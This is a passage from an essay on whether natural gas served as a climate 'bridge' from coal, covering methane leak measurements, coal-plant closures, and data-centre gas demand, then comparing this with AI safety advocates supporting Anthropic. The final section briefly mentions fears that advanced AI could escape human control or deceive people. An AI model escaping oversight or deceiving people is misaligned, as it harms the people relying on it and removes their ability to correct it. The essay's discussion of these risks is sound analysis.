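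This depends on how much one cares about warming in 2035 compared with warming in 2100, so no measurement can settle it. But a 20-year count seems too short to be the only test of a power plant, because plants usually run much longer and their carbon dioxide outlasts them. Ignoring the first 20 years also seems wrong. EDF proposed a stricter rule, "Do No Harm," under which no energy policy should add to warming on any time frame.

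Ramón Alvarez, an EDF scientist, and four co-authors had worked out in 2012 what that rule required. A GWP compares single releases of gas, but a power plant emits for as long as it runs, so they modelled continuous emissions and compared the warming year by year. Environmental Defense Fund's *New paper quantifies what it will take to get sustained benefits* (2012) reports that a new gas plant warms the climate less than a new coal plant at every point in time if leaks stay under 3.2 percent. The threshold is lower than 4.6 percent because new coal plants are more efficient, and because gas has to cause less warming from the first year, before any of the methane has had time to decay.

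If more than 3.2 percent of the gas leaks, gas starts out worse for the climate than coal and becomes better later. The same method gave a much worse result for transport. At the leak rates EPA then assumed, converting heavy diesel trucks to gas would have harmed the climate for nearly 300 years before helping it.

### The dispute at Cornell

In April 2011, Howarth and colleagues published an estimate of shale gas leaks that gave opponents of fracking a climate argument as well as a local one. They estimated that between 3.6 and 7.9 percent of the gas a shale well produces over its lifetime escapes. They attributed 1.9 percent to gas that escapes with the returning water for a week or so after fracturing and when the plugs in the well are drilled out, compared with 0.01 percent for a conventional well. Ordinary leaks and venting at the site lost another 0.3 to 1.9 percent, pipelines and storage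 lost 1.4 to 3.6 percent, and smaller sources accounted for the rest.

They concluded that shale gas was at least 20 percent worse for the climate than coal over 20 years, and perhaps more than twice as bad, but that the two were comparable over 100 years.

They acknowledged that the data on new wells were "not well documented" and that many values came from slides companies had shown at government workshops. But they compared the fuels by the heat each produced, which ignores that gas power plants are more efficient than coal plants. They used a 20-year GWP of 105, from new research with a margin of error of plus or minus 23 percent. The IPCC's current value of 82.5 is just above the bottom of that range.

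Cathles and colleagues objected to nearly every step. Their best point was about the Haynesville Shale in Louisiana, which had the highest losses in Howarth's table. Its loss figure was close to the wells' peak production rate, as if gas had escaped at full flow while the wells were still largely full of water. According to the source for that figure, the companies had captured and sold the gas. Venting as much as Howarth and colleagues suggested would have wasted about $1 million of gas per well in ten days and created a serious risk of explosion. Cathles and colleagues estimated total leaks at 0.9 to 2.2 percent and concluded that gas had half, or perhaps a third, of coal's climate impact.

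They also chose figures that favoured their conclusion. They compared a gas plant that was 60 percent efficient with an old coal plant that was 30 percent efficient, and used a 100-year GWP of 33 for methane. Under those assumptions, gas is better for the climate than coal until 17 or 18 percent of it leaks. When they instead compared the fuels per unit of heat over 20 years, the break-even leakage rate was about 2 percent.

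The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, listed the competing leakage thresholds: 2 percent from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, 3.2 percent from EDF and up to 18 percent from Cathles. They differed mostly because the scientists were answering different questions, about heat or electricity, old coal plants or new ones, and the next two decades or the whole century. The disagreement that new evidence could settle was about how much gas leaked.

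### Measuring the leaks

The official figures did little to settle the question. Until 2011, according to EDF, EPA estimated the gas industry's methane emissions from data collected in the early 1990s. It then revised its estimates for a few types of source, using reports from companies in a voluntary programme, which roughly doubled the industry's total. EDF calculated that the new figures implied a leak rate of 2.4 percent for 2009. By 2013 EPA had lowered its estimate to about 1.5 percent. Climate Central's *Natural Gas and Climate Change* concluded at the time that there were too few measurements to know the national average with confidence.

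EDF's chief scientist, Steven Hamburg, wanted the industry to cut leaks to 1 percent, which he called "the magic number". EDF also organised a series of field studies, including the one with nine gas companies that opponents distrusted. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018), by EDF scientists and colleagues at 15 other institutions, combined several years of such research. It mainly used measurements taken downwind of whole facilities, often with little or no warning to the operators. It scaled these up to the whole country and checked them against aircraft measurements over nine producing areas.

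The result was 13 million tonnes of methane emissions in 2015, or 2.3 percent of gross gas production. This was about 60 percent more than EPA's estimate, which did little to support the suspicion that working with the companies would lead EDF to underestimate emissions.

EPA's estimate was too low mainly because EPA multiplied the number of valves, pumps and other parts by a typical leak for each. That works well enough for equipment that is working normally, but a small share of sites, where something has gone wrong, releases much of the methane. When researchers flew over about 8,000 production sites with an infrared camera, they saw large plumes at about 4 percent of them, and nine-tenths of the plumes came from the hatches and vents of storage tanks. Surveys on the ground tended to miss such sites. Companies with clean sites were probably more willing to let researchers in, and workers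 tend to be careful when they expect a measurement team.

Alvarez and colleagues calculated that the methane did about as much warming over 20 years as the carbon dioxide from burning the gas, or 31 percent as much over 100 years. Their 20-year figure is higher than the roughly 70 percent that the formula above gives for a leak rate of 2.3 percent, partly because they counted all the methane from oil and gas operations, including some from wells drilled for oil, against the gas that customers used. They also noted that over 20 years the methane had about the same effect as the carbon dioxide from all American coal plants in 2015. Most of that gas went to heating, industry and other uses, so this comparison does not mean that gas power was as bad as coal power. Resources' *Understanding a new study on oil and gas methane emissions* called the findings the best evidence to date.

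Later measurements covered more of the country. Aircraft surveys published in 2024, with about a million site measurements, found that losses averaged about 3 percent of production across six regions, ranging from 0.75 percent in one gas-rich region to 9.6 percent in a fast-growing oil region. For *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) used an instrument called MethaneAIR, on a jet flying at 12 kilometres, to map 12 basins that accounted for 70 percent of onshore production in 2023. They found a loss rate of 1.6 percent, about five times what EPA reported. Losses exceeded 7 percent in the Uinta and Piceance basins of Utah and Colorado, where production is low and the equipment may be older.

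The 1.6 percent figure is not quite comparable with the 2.3 percent from 2018, because the flights covered producing regions and missed many of the pipelines that carry gas to distant customers. Alvarez and colleagues attributed about 85 percent of emissions to production, gathering and processing, which would be roughly 2 percent of the gas produced. So leaks may have fallen somewhat between 2015 and 2023, but differences in method could also explain the lower figure.

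MethaneSAT, an $88 million satellite that EDF launched in 2024 and lost contact with in June 2025, let researchers compare basins using a single instrument. Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* (2026) reports losses equal to 0.6 percent of marketed gas in the Appalachian Basin and more than 20 percent in a basin in Iraq. In one part of the Permian Basin that straddles the state line, the loss rate was about 1.2 percent in New Mexico, which regulates methane, and 3.1 percent in Texas, which doesn't. Rob Jackson, a Stanford scientist who was not involved, noted that the assessment gave a single figure for each basin without a margin of error. Measuring losses against marketed gas can also make oil regions look worse, since companies there burn off some of their gas instead of selling it.

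A 2025 study backed by gas producers supports the low Appalachian figure. It found a loss rate of 0.52 percent across the basin's supply chain, according to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers. Expand Energy, the successor to Chesapeake, was one of the companies that contributed data. The basin includes the Marcellus Shale, which New York's activists fought to keep closed to drilling. Marcellus gas now seems to have one of the lowest leak rates in the country, though drillers may have leaked much more in 2009, when few captured the gas that came up with flowback water.

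The table applies the formula to these leak rates to compare gas with coal, using the same two plants as before. It leaves out methane from coal mines, so it slightly understates the case for gas.

| Leak rate | Source of the figure | Gas footprint as a share of coal's, 20 years | Gas footprint as a share of coal's, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No leaks | 41% | 41% |
| 0.6% | Appalachian Basin, 2024–25 (Inside Climate News) | 48% | 43% |
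| 1.6% | US producing regions, 2023 (MacKay and colleagues) | 61% | 48% |
| 2.3% | US supply chain, 2015 (Alvarez and colleagues) | 70% | 51% |
| 3.6% | Low estimate for shale gas, 2011 (Howarth and colleagues) | 87% | 57% |
| 7.9% | High estimate for shale gas, 2011 (Howarth and colleagues) | 146% | 79% |

Cathles and colleagues were closer on the national leak rate. The best estimate for 2015 is just above the top of their range and well below the bottom of Howarth's. But Howarth and colleagues were right that the official numbers were out of date and too low, and leak rates in the leakiest basins fall within their range. Over 20 years, a power plant that burned only gas from the Uinta Basin would be worse for the climate than a coal plant.

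In 2024 Howarth extended his argument to gas liquefied for export. Chilling gas to −162°C takes a lot of energy, and the tankers burn fuel and leak some methane. He estimated that exported American gas had a footprint 33 percent larger than coal's over 20 years. He again compared the fuels per unit of heat, so his estimate is open to the objection that Cathles and colleagues raised in 2011. At the efficiencies used above, electricity from the exported gas would have a footprint about 7 percent smaller than electricity from coal. The leak rates are too uncertain for a difference that small to show which fuel is better, and it is far from the 50 percent saving that supporters of gas used to cite. The Sierra Club's 2006 draft policy had accepted imported liquefied gas as a transitional fuel, which on these figures was one of the weaker forms of the bridge argument.

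### Deaths from air pollution

Gas has a much clearer advantage over coal for people's lungs and hearts. EDF notes that gas plants emit almost no sulphur dioxide or soot and no mercury. In September 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that air pollution from European power plants caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and 2.8 from gas. At those rates, a mid-sized plant that makes 3 terawatt-hours a year would cause about 74 deaths a year if it burned coal and 8 if it burned gas. The estimates are very uncertain (the range for coal is about 6 to 98 deaths per terawatt-hour), but the same uncertainties affect both fuels, so the ratio is more reliable than either number.

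American data support an estimate of this size. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023) combined older Americans' Medicare records with a model of how pollution travels from each coal plant, and attributed more than 43,000 deaths a year between 1999 and 2007 to fine particles from the plants. Coal plants generated about 2,000 terawatt-hours a year at the time, so there were roughly 22 deaths per terawatt-hour.

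By 2020 the annual death toll had fallen to about 1,600, or roughly 2 per terawatt-hour, because companies had closed many of the dirtiest plants and fitted others with equipment that removes sulphur. The health case for gas was therefore strongest against old plants without this equipment, and weaker against the new plants that utilities proposed in 2007, which would have had modern controls.

These figures cover only pollution from the power plants. Drilling has its own health risks, which New York's health commissioner thought too uncertain to accept. Still, it is odd that the argument over gas as a bridge fuel was mostly about climate, because the lives saved by closing an old coal plant did not depend on the unknown methane leak rate or on whether warming was measured over 20 or 100 years.

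### What supporters could have known in 2007

By 2007 a few good studies had compared the climate effects of gas and coal, and Howarth and colleagues summarise them. Hayhoe and colleagues warned in 2002 that switching from coal to gas could worsen warming for up to several decades in many of their scenarios, although it helped in the long run. In 2005 Lelieveld and colleagues estimated that gas was better than coal over 20 years if less than 5.6 percent of it leaked, and that about 1.4 percent actually did. A 2007 study by Jaramillo and colleagues also found that gas was better over 100 years.

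On that evidence, gas looked better for the climate than coal by a comfortable margin. The GWPs used for methane were lower than today's, but this made little difference. With the IPCC's 2007 figure of 72 over 20 years, the break-even leak rate in the worked example rises only from 4.6 to 5.2 percent. The estimate of the actual leak rate was weaker, because much of the evidence for it came from EPA's 1996 study, which covered only companies that had volunteered and did not sample sites at random.

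Supporters had some warning of this. Stephen Schneider had raised the problem of leaks by 1990. In October 2009, while Carl Pope was promoting gas around the country, the *New York Times* reported that government scientists and industry officials thought the real leak rate was "almost certainly higher" than EPA's estimate. Nobody could have known yet how much shale wells leaked, or that a few malfunctioning sites released so much of the methane.

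Supporters were right that gas power was, on average, better for the climate than coal power over both 20 and 100 years. But "half the emissions" was a fair summary only over 100 years. Over 20 years, at the leak rate measured for 2015, the saving was about 30 percent. Supporters were also more confident than the evidence allowed, because nobody in 2009 could rule out a national leak rate of 5 percent, which would have eliminated the short-term benefit. Chesapeake had thousands of wells where scientists could have measured leaks, and the Sierra Club could reasonably have required access to them in return for its support.

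## What replaced the coal plants?

For gas to serve as a bridge, it has to be cleaner than coal, replace coal, and later be replaced by clean power. In the almost two decades since the Sierra Club set out to stop the new coal plants, gas has replaced much of the coal power, but nothing has yet replaced gas.

### Beyond Coal's record

By Pope's count, companies built only 30 of the 150 coal plants that were in the queue in February 2007. Grist reported in 2012 that the Club had stopped 166 proposals. The list of proposals kept changing, which probably explains the difference. Both counts make the campaign look more effective than it was, since developers would have dropped many of the plants anyway.

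The dates of the cancellations give some idea of how much credit the campaign can claim. Dorn (2009), writing for the Earth Policy Institute, counted 95 plants that companies had cancelled or postponed since the start of 2007. The first year accounted for 59 of them and the second for 24, and at least a dozen more followed by the end of March 2009. Gas was still expensive in 2007 and the financial crisis had barely begun, so neither cheap gas nor the crisis explains that year's total. Dorn points to local opposition, lawsuits and uncertainty about the future cost of carbon emissions. Chesapeake's first gift arrived around the middle of 2007, too late to explain much of that year's total either.

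The recession makes it harder to assign credit for the later cancellations. Dynegy, a Houston power company, and its partner were planning more new coal plants than any other company. According to Global Energy Monitor's *Sierra (Climate Hope, Chapter 15)*, the Club began a campaign against Dynegy in February 2008 and delivered 10,000 letters and e-mails to its annual meeting that May. In December the chief executive said Dynegy would reconsider all six of its remaining projects, citing both the economy and hardening opposition. Its former partner had cancelled three of the six by the end of April 2009.

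The Club's lawyers also persuaded an EPA appeals board that a proposed plant in Utah had to use the best available technology to limit its carbon dioxide. The ruling temporarily froze applications for coal plants across the country.

Utilities cut their demand forecasts after 2008, and Grunwald points out in *Can the war on coal still be won?* that nobody needed so many new plants of any kind. Many of the proposals would therefore have died even without the Club's opposition. But a utility that had started building in 2007 would probably have finished, and customers would have paid for the plant for decades. Pope says that almost all of the 30 completed plants became "economic white elephants". The campaign's most valuable work may have been delaying projects in 2007 and 2008 until the market turned against them.

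The Sierra Club began trying to close older coal plants around 2010. Its *Beyond Coal* page now lists 390 of those plants as retired or due to retire and 140 as active. The page counts retirements regardless of their cause.

### Electricity from 2007 to 2025

The table shows how much electricity American power plants generated from each source, in terawatt-hours and as a share of the total. The figures come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), including Electric Power Annual's *Summary Statistics for the United States* for 2007 and *Total Electric Power Industry Summary Statistics, 2025 and 2024*. The wind and solar figures for 2025 come from *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* (Peterson and Francis, 2026). The solar figures cover only large installations. Rooftop panels and other small systems generated another 93 terawatt-hours in 2025.

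| Source | 2007 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,016 (49%) | 1,239 (30%) | 735 (17%) |
| Gas | 897 (22%) | 1,378 (34%) | about 1,800 (40%) |
| Wind | 34 (1%) | 227 (6%) | 464 (10%) |
| Solar | 1 (under 0.1%) | 36 (1%) | 296 (7%) |

Between 2007 and 2016, annual generation from coal fell by 777 terawatt-hours. Gas rose by 482, wind and solar together rose by 228, and total generation fell slightly. McClendon had told his shareholders that the demand would go to natural gas, and he was mostly right.

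Since 2016, wind and solar power have grown by nearly 500 terawatt-hours and gas power by roughly 420. Gas power is now at about twice its 2007 level, though it fell by 3.3 percent in 2025, which Inside Climate News' *Texas Seizes the Solar Crown From California* attributes largely to high gas prices. Solar grew by about a third that year and filled part of the gap, but coal power also rose, by 12.7 percent. Gas and coal still compete for the same customers, and some of them go back to coal when gas gets more expensive.

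### Cheap gas, regulation and campaigns

Most economists attribute coal's decline mainly to cheap gas. In *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors*, Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock (2018) studied 2008 to 2016, when American coal production fell by 37 percent. They used monthly data from each state to estimate how coal's share of electricity responded when gas became cheaper relative to coal. They also compared companies' planned closures just before and just after a new federal rule on mercury. They estimated that the change in relative prices caused 92 percent of the fall in production, environmental regulations 6 percent, and state requirements for renewable power 2 percent.

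The 92 percent looks high compared with the table. Even if every extra unit of gas power between 2007 and 2016 had replaced coal, gas would account for only 62 percent of coal's decline. Wind, solar and lower demand made up the rest, and cheap gas does not obviously explain why companies built wind farms. Coglianese and colleagues did check whether growth in renewables had distorted their results. They looked at coal's share of fossil-fuel power alone and found that it responded to prices at least as strongly.

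Other studies divide the credit differently, partly because they use a different baseline. Coglianese and colleagues describe one by Houser, Bordoff and Marsten, who compared coal use with the government's 2006 forecast. They attributed 49 percent of the shortfall to cheap gas, 26 percent to weak demand and 18 percent to renewables. The recession matters a lot in that comparison because the government had expected demand to keep growing, but it matters little when the baseline is actual coal use in 2008, which Coglianese and colleagues used.

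The best-known estimate of why coal declined starts from the amount Americans burned in 2008 and compares it with 2016, so it cannot count plants that were never built. Because Chesapeake paid mainly for the Sierra Club's campaign to stop new plants, the estimate leaves out most of what the company's money was for.

One study isolates the effect of Beyond Coal, though only on existing plants. In *Kicking Ash* (2021), Drake and York modeled how different influences lengthened or shortened the lives of individual coal units, using closures between 2008 and 2016. When the campaign targeted a unit, its expected life fell by an average of 24.4 months. In The Conversation, they compared this with the federal rule on pollution that drifts across state lines, which took about 21 months off the life of each unit it affected but had a larger total effect because it affected many more units. They found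 no significant effect from the level of gas prices, although less volatile prices did bring closures forward.

The finding that gas prices had no effect is surprising, because another careful study attributes almost everything to them. The results differ partly because the two studies measure different things. If gas gets cheaper, a utility can run its coal plant for fewer hours the same week, and coal production falls. Closing the plant for good is a separate decision, and a utility with a guaranteed income may put it off for years.

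*How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?* (Storrow, 2019) quotes people who disagree about the answer. Hans Daniels, who ran a coal-trading consultancy, thought the Club's impact had "paled compared to cold, hard economics". Leah Stokes, who studies climate policy, replied that economics alone could not close plants in every state. Many utilities can charge customers for the cost of an uneconomic plant if state regulators agree, so somebody has to object at the hearing. Beyond Coal sent lawyers to do that, but it did not always work. In Oklahoma, Grunwald writes, the Club won a state supreme court case against an expensive upgrade to a coal plant, but the utility went ahead and regulators eventually let it charge customers for the work.

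So the campaign probably shortened the lives of coal plants by an amount that matters but is small compared with the 50 or 60 years they usually run. The estimate of 24.4 months may be somewhat too high. Grunwald says the campaign went after the least efficient plants, and if its lawyers could spot weaknesses that don't appear in the data, they would have chosen plants that were about to close anyway. The estimate also covers the years when Bloomberg was funding the campaign, and nobody seems to have made a similar one for the years when Chesapeake was.

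### How much coal does gas have to displace?

None of this yet says whether it was a good idea to support gas. That depends on the displacement share, *d*, which is the part of the added gas power that replaces coal. The rest replaces something else, or supplies demand that would not otherwise have existed. If a unit of gas power does an amount of harm *g*, and a unit of coal power does *c*, then one more unit of gas power changes the total harm by:

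change in harm = *g* − *d* × *c*

Supporting gas therefore helps only if *d* is greater than *g*/*c*. For the two plants in the break-even example, that ratio is about 0.41 if no gas leaks, so more than about 41 percent of the new gas power has to replace coal. If 3 percent of the gas leaks and methane's warming effect is measured over 20 years, the ratio is about 0.79.

This test treats everything else that gas displaces as harmless. That is about right for wind, solar and nuclear power, but too strict if a new gas plant replaces an old, inefficient one. The test also leaves out any benefits of the extra electricity.

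Gas probably replaced enough coal between 2007 and 2016 to reduce warming. Demand was flat, so the extra gas power had to replace something, and coal was the only large source in decline. But we don't know how much wind and solar would have grown if gas had stayed expensive. Suppose they would have grown twice as fast, adding another 228 terawatt-hours. Then 254 of the 482 terawatt-hours of extra gas power replaced coal, and *d* was 0.53. That is enough if we ignore leaks. At the leak rate measured for 2015, it is barely enough over 100 years, where *d* must exceed 0.51, and too little over 20 years, where *d* must exceed 0.70. However, doubling the growth of wind and solar would have been hard at their prices in those years, so the true share was probably higher than 0.53.

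Drake and York estimate that when a coal unit retired, other coal plants made up 40 percent of the electricity it had supplied. If gas plants made up the other 60 percent, the closure cut carbon dioxide by about 35 percent of what the unit had emitted. The saving was about 13 percent if 3 percent of the gas leaked and warming was measured over 20 years. If wind made up the 60 percent, the saving was 60 percent. Drake and York estimate that all the retirements together cut carbon dioxide by a net 104 to 178 million tonnes a year.

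The test shows whether more gas power helps, but not how much of it a supporter is responsible for. Drillers had good reason to produce shale gas whether or not the Sierra Club approved. Carl Pope's speeches may have won the industry some support in Congress, but they probably had little effect on the price of gas, which is what drove utilities to switch.

### How cheap gas could slow down clean power

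A displacement share measured over a few years leaves out what happens to clean technology afterwards. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, built an economic model to include it. The model works roughly like this:

1. Power companies make electricity from coal, gas or clean sources, and can partly replace one with another. Coal and gas power need both a power plant and fuel, while the clean sources need no fuel.
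2. Fracking makes gas cheaper to extract. Gas power then replaces some coal power and some clean power (the substitution effect). Electricity also gets cheaper, so people use more of it (the scale effect).
3. Researchers choose between improving fossil-fuel plants and improving clean technology, and they go where the profits are. Cheap gas enlarges the market for better gas plants, so some of them leave clean technology.
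4. The effect builds on itself. Each year's research makes its own side more productive, which enlarges that side's market and attracts more research the next year.

In the short run, emissions fall if the substitution effect is larger than the scale effect. The substitution effect is *ε* × (gas's share of emissions − gas's share of spending on electricity), where *ε* measures how easily one source replaces another. Acemoglu and colleagues set *ε* at 1.86. In their data for 2006 to 2010, gas accounted for about 32 percent of spending. At the emission rates in the worked example, it produced about 15 percent of the carbon dioxide, so the substitution effect is −0.31. The scale effect is about +0.13, which makes the total about −0.18. Because fuel is about four-fifths of the cost of gas power, a 10 percent improvement in gas extraction cuts emissions by roughly 1.4 percent.

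The long-run outcome depends on how good clean technology is when the boom begins. If it is already far enough ahead, clean power still wins, but later, and emissions are higher for a time than they would have been without the boom. If it is far behind, fossil fuels win with or without the boom. Between these cases, clean power would have won without the boom but loses because of it, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a "fossil-fuel trap".

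They then fitted the model to the American electricity industry. In the model, the shale boom lowers carbon dioxide emissions by about 4.5 percent in the short run but raises them by 30 to 35 percent by 2100. With the weak climate policies of 2006 to 2020, the country falls into the trap. It would have escaped, after a long delay, if the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's main climate law, had stayed in place permanently. Under ideal policy, which combines a carbon tax with large enough subsidies for clean research, cheap gas leaves people better off. This is close to what Resources for the Future said in 2009.

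The evidence for the third step of the model comes from patents. Renewable energy's share of American patents fell from 1.9 percent in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016, as shale gas took off. Using data from 32 countries, Acemoglu and colleagues found that when gas prices were 1 percent higher, the ratio of clean to fossil-fuel patents by domestic inventors was about 0.25 percent higher. That is a fairly weak relationship. The price of gas fell from about $8 to $2.50 between 2008 and 2012, which on this estimate would lower that ratio by about a quarter. The renewable share of all patents fell by more than half. The two measures are not the same, and the relationship is stronger if one includes changes that affected all countries at once, but gas prices were probably not the only cause. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that inventors may have used up the easier ideas, and patenting also fell in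 France and Germany, which produce no shale gas.

A more basic reason to doubt the gloomier forecasts is that wind, solar and batteries became much cheaper while patents were falling, partly because Chinese factories learned to make them in enormous numbers. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that research still accounts for a large part of the fall in cost, and that clean power would have improved faster without the boom. That seems likely, but a model in which the future of solar power depends on American researchers may overstate how much American gas can affect it. The short-run saving is better supported than the prediction for 2100.

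### Other models, and the case for gas as a partner

In *Limited impact on decadal-scale climate change from increased use of natural gas* (2014), Haewon McJeon and co-authors ran five models of the whole energy system, assuming that cheap unconventional gas would become available worldwide. In the models, gas use in 2050 rose by up to 170 percent, but carbon dioxide emissions changed by between −2 and +11 percent. Cheap gas displaced coal, but it also displaced nuclear and renewable power and encouraged people to use more energy, so the effects on emissions roughly cancelled out.

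Christine Shearer and co-authors found much the same for American electricity in *The effect of natural gas supply on US renewable energy and CO2 emissions* (2014). With no new climate policy and a leak rate of 1.5 percent, they projected that total emissions between 2013 and 2055 would be only 2 percent lower if gas was plentiful than if it was scarce. Changing the leak rate to zero or 3 percent made little difference, and only climate policy cut emissions by much.

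These results don't contradict the good record of gas up to 2016, when there was plenty of coal power to replace and little wind or solar to crowd out. As coal shrinks and clean power gets cheaper, each new unit of gas power is less likely to replace coal. A bridge fuel can therefore pass the displacement test at first and fail it later, even if the fuel itself gets no dirtier.

Supporters of gas have a good answer to part of this. Wind and solar plants produce power only when there is wind or sun, so a grid needs other sources to fill the gaps. Many gas plants can start or change their output quickly, while most coal and nuclear plants are slower. In *Bridging the gap* (2018), Elena Verdolini, Francesco Vona and David Popp tested whether fast-reacting fossil-fuel plants help renewables grow, using data from 26 wealthy countries between 1990 and 2013. They found that a 1 percent rise in the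 share of fast-reacting fossil-fuel capacity was associated with a 0.88 percent rise in renewable capacity in the long run. On that evidence, gas plants helped countries build wind and solar farms rather than crowding them out.

This is an argument for having gas plants, though, not for running them all day. A plant that fills the gaps may run for a few hundred hours a year and burn little gas. On this view, the Sierra Club's 2016 decision to oppose even plants that run only at peak times was the weakest part of its new policy. Batteries have since taken over some of this work, so the argument is weaker than it was ten years ago. Grunwald reports that American battery storage grew by two-thirds in 2024.

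### Gas plants for data centres

Artificial intelligence is the most recent test of whether gas will be replaced. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and American demand is growing again after more than a decade with little change. In August 2026, Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* reported 378 gigawatts of gas power in development in the United States, up from 252 in January. Half of it, 189 gigawatts, would supply data centres directly. Building all 378 gigawatts would enlarge the country's gas fleet by about two-thirds and cost more than $647 billion.

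Companies will not build everything they have proposed, and only 52 gigawatts were under construction. *Gas hype vs. reality* (Geman and Harder, 2026) quotes Michael Thomas, who runs a market research firm, as saying that about 30 percent of proposed American gas projects have historically gone into operation. He expects 20 to 25 percent this time. At 30 percent, the country would add about 11 gigawatts a year for a decade, slightly more than the average for 2005 to 2024. Texas has almost a third of the proposed capacity, and its governor stopped construction of new data centres in August, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *AI boom makes U.S. top builder of new gas-fired power plants* (2026). The list of proposals is probably inflated, as the list of 151 coal plants was in 2007.

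If companies build even 30 percent of the gas plants meant for data centres and run them 60 percent of the time, the plants will emit nearly 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is within the range that Drake and York estimated for the emissions avoided by closing coal plants.

These plants also do badly on the displacement test. A gas plant that supplies a new data centre isn't replacing a coal plant, so *d* may be close to zero. It is probably a little above zero, because a utility that can't get enough gas power may keep an old coal plant open instead. Companies are already keeping coal plants open. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, found that they retired less than one gigawatt of coal power in 2025, the least since 2009. Plant owners gave expected demand as one reason, and the federal government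 has ordered some plants to stay open. But gas would need a displacement share of at least 0.41, and plants built mainly for new demand seem unlikely to reach it.

Clean power still makes up most of the planned capacity in Taylor and Reolfi's count, which covers only projects that developers have reported to the government. But gas plants run for more hours than wind and solar farms, so the planned gas plants would produce about as much electricity as the planned wind and solar. Congress has also ended the tax credits for wind and solar early. To qualify, projects must have started construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, those subsidies kept the country out of the fossil-fuel trap. The transition has slowed but is continuing. In *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years*, published in January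 2026, EIA still expected wind and solar to rise from about 18 percent of the power industry's output in 2025 to 21 percent in 2027.

Lock-in comes partly from the plants themselves. A gas plant that opens in 2028 could easily run until the 2060s, and once the owner has paid for it, the plant only has to earn more than the cost of its fuel and upkeep to be worth running. Investors' expectations also contribute. Blackstone, a large private equity firm, raised $8.7 billion in 2026 for a fund with "energy transition" in its name, and it sees gas and data centres as opportunities. Corona (2026), in *On Wall Street, the 'energy transition' includes natural gas and data centers*, quotes an analyst who says many investors "do consider gas a transition fuel". The gas companies' own 1989 study projected that the bridge would last until 2010.

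The Sierra Club now campaigns against gas as it has against coal, and its stated aim in *We're Moving Beyond Coal and Gas* is to stop all new gas infrastructure. In 2015 it was still more relaxed in practice. That year, Grunwald watched one of its lawyers in Oklahoma decline to object when a utility proposed converting a coal boiler to gas, and he sat in on a strategy meeting she held with a gas industry group.

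The new campaign has had some success. In Minnesota, the utility Xcel Energy planned to meet demand from data centres with nearly as much new gas power as wind power. After the Club's team worked with state regulators, Xcel agreed to delay all but one small gas plant and to build twice as much wind power and five times as much solar as it had first proposed. Economics again favoured the Club, because gas prices were rising and gas plants were taking longer to build than wind or solar farms, unlike in 2009, when gas was getting cheaper and clean power was still expensive.

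## How far does the comparison with AI developers hold?

AI safety advocates have their own version of the bridge argument. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost all intellectual work. Advocates fear that such systems could escape human control, or help someone carry out a devastating cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Few expect to stop the companies soon, so many support whichever one they consider the most careful. That is usually Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Supporters work there, advise others to apply, invest in it, or speak well of it to politicians.

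### The case for backing a cautious developer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the company's own version of the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully companies train and test their models, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He says a careful company that also succeeds commercially can therefore reduce the risk from the whole industry because others will copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

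Amodei says Anthropic influences other AI companies partly through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name a practice or a company, so the claim is hard to check, but it is plausible in an industry where a few thousand researchers can choose their employer.

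Another argument is that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work where those models are. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He compared studying their alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

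A developer can also help pass laws. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. He also wants a limit on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. Politicians may take such requests more seriously from a company that would have to obey the rules, much as they took praise of gas more seriously from the Sierra Club than from drillers.

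Finally, a careful developer might take the place of less careful ones. A campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to the ones that respond to shame. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies that care less about safety, or to China. On this view, it is better for a careful company to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) than for a careless one to get there a few years later.

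### The case against

Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), describes Anthropic as running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the safety gains justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

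The history partly supports the critics. Concern about safety helped motivate the founding of OpenAI as a counterweight to Google's DeepMind, and then of Anthropic as a counterweight to OpenAI. Each time, the attempt to create a more careful company added another competitor. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which encouraged other companies to build large language models.

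Anthropic was more reluctant to compete in its early years. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. A year later it was releasing models that it presented as the best available. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, such as needing revenue to pay for research, but people who had supported it as a company that stayed slightly behind were now supporting one of the leaders.

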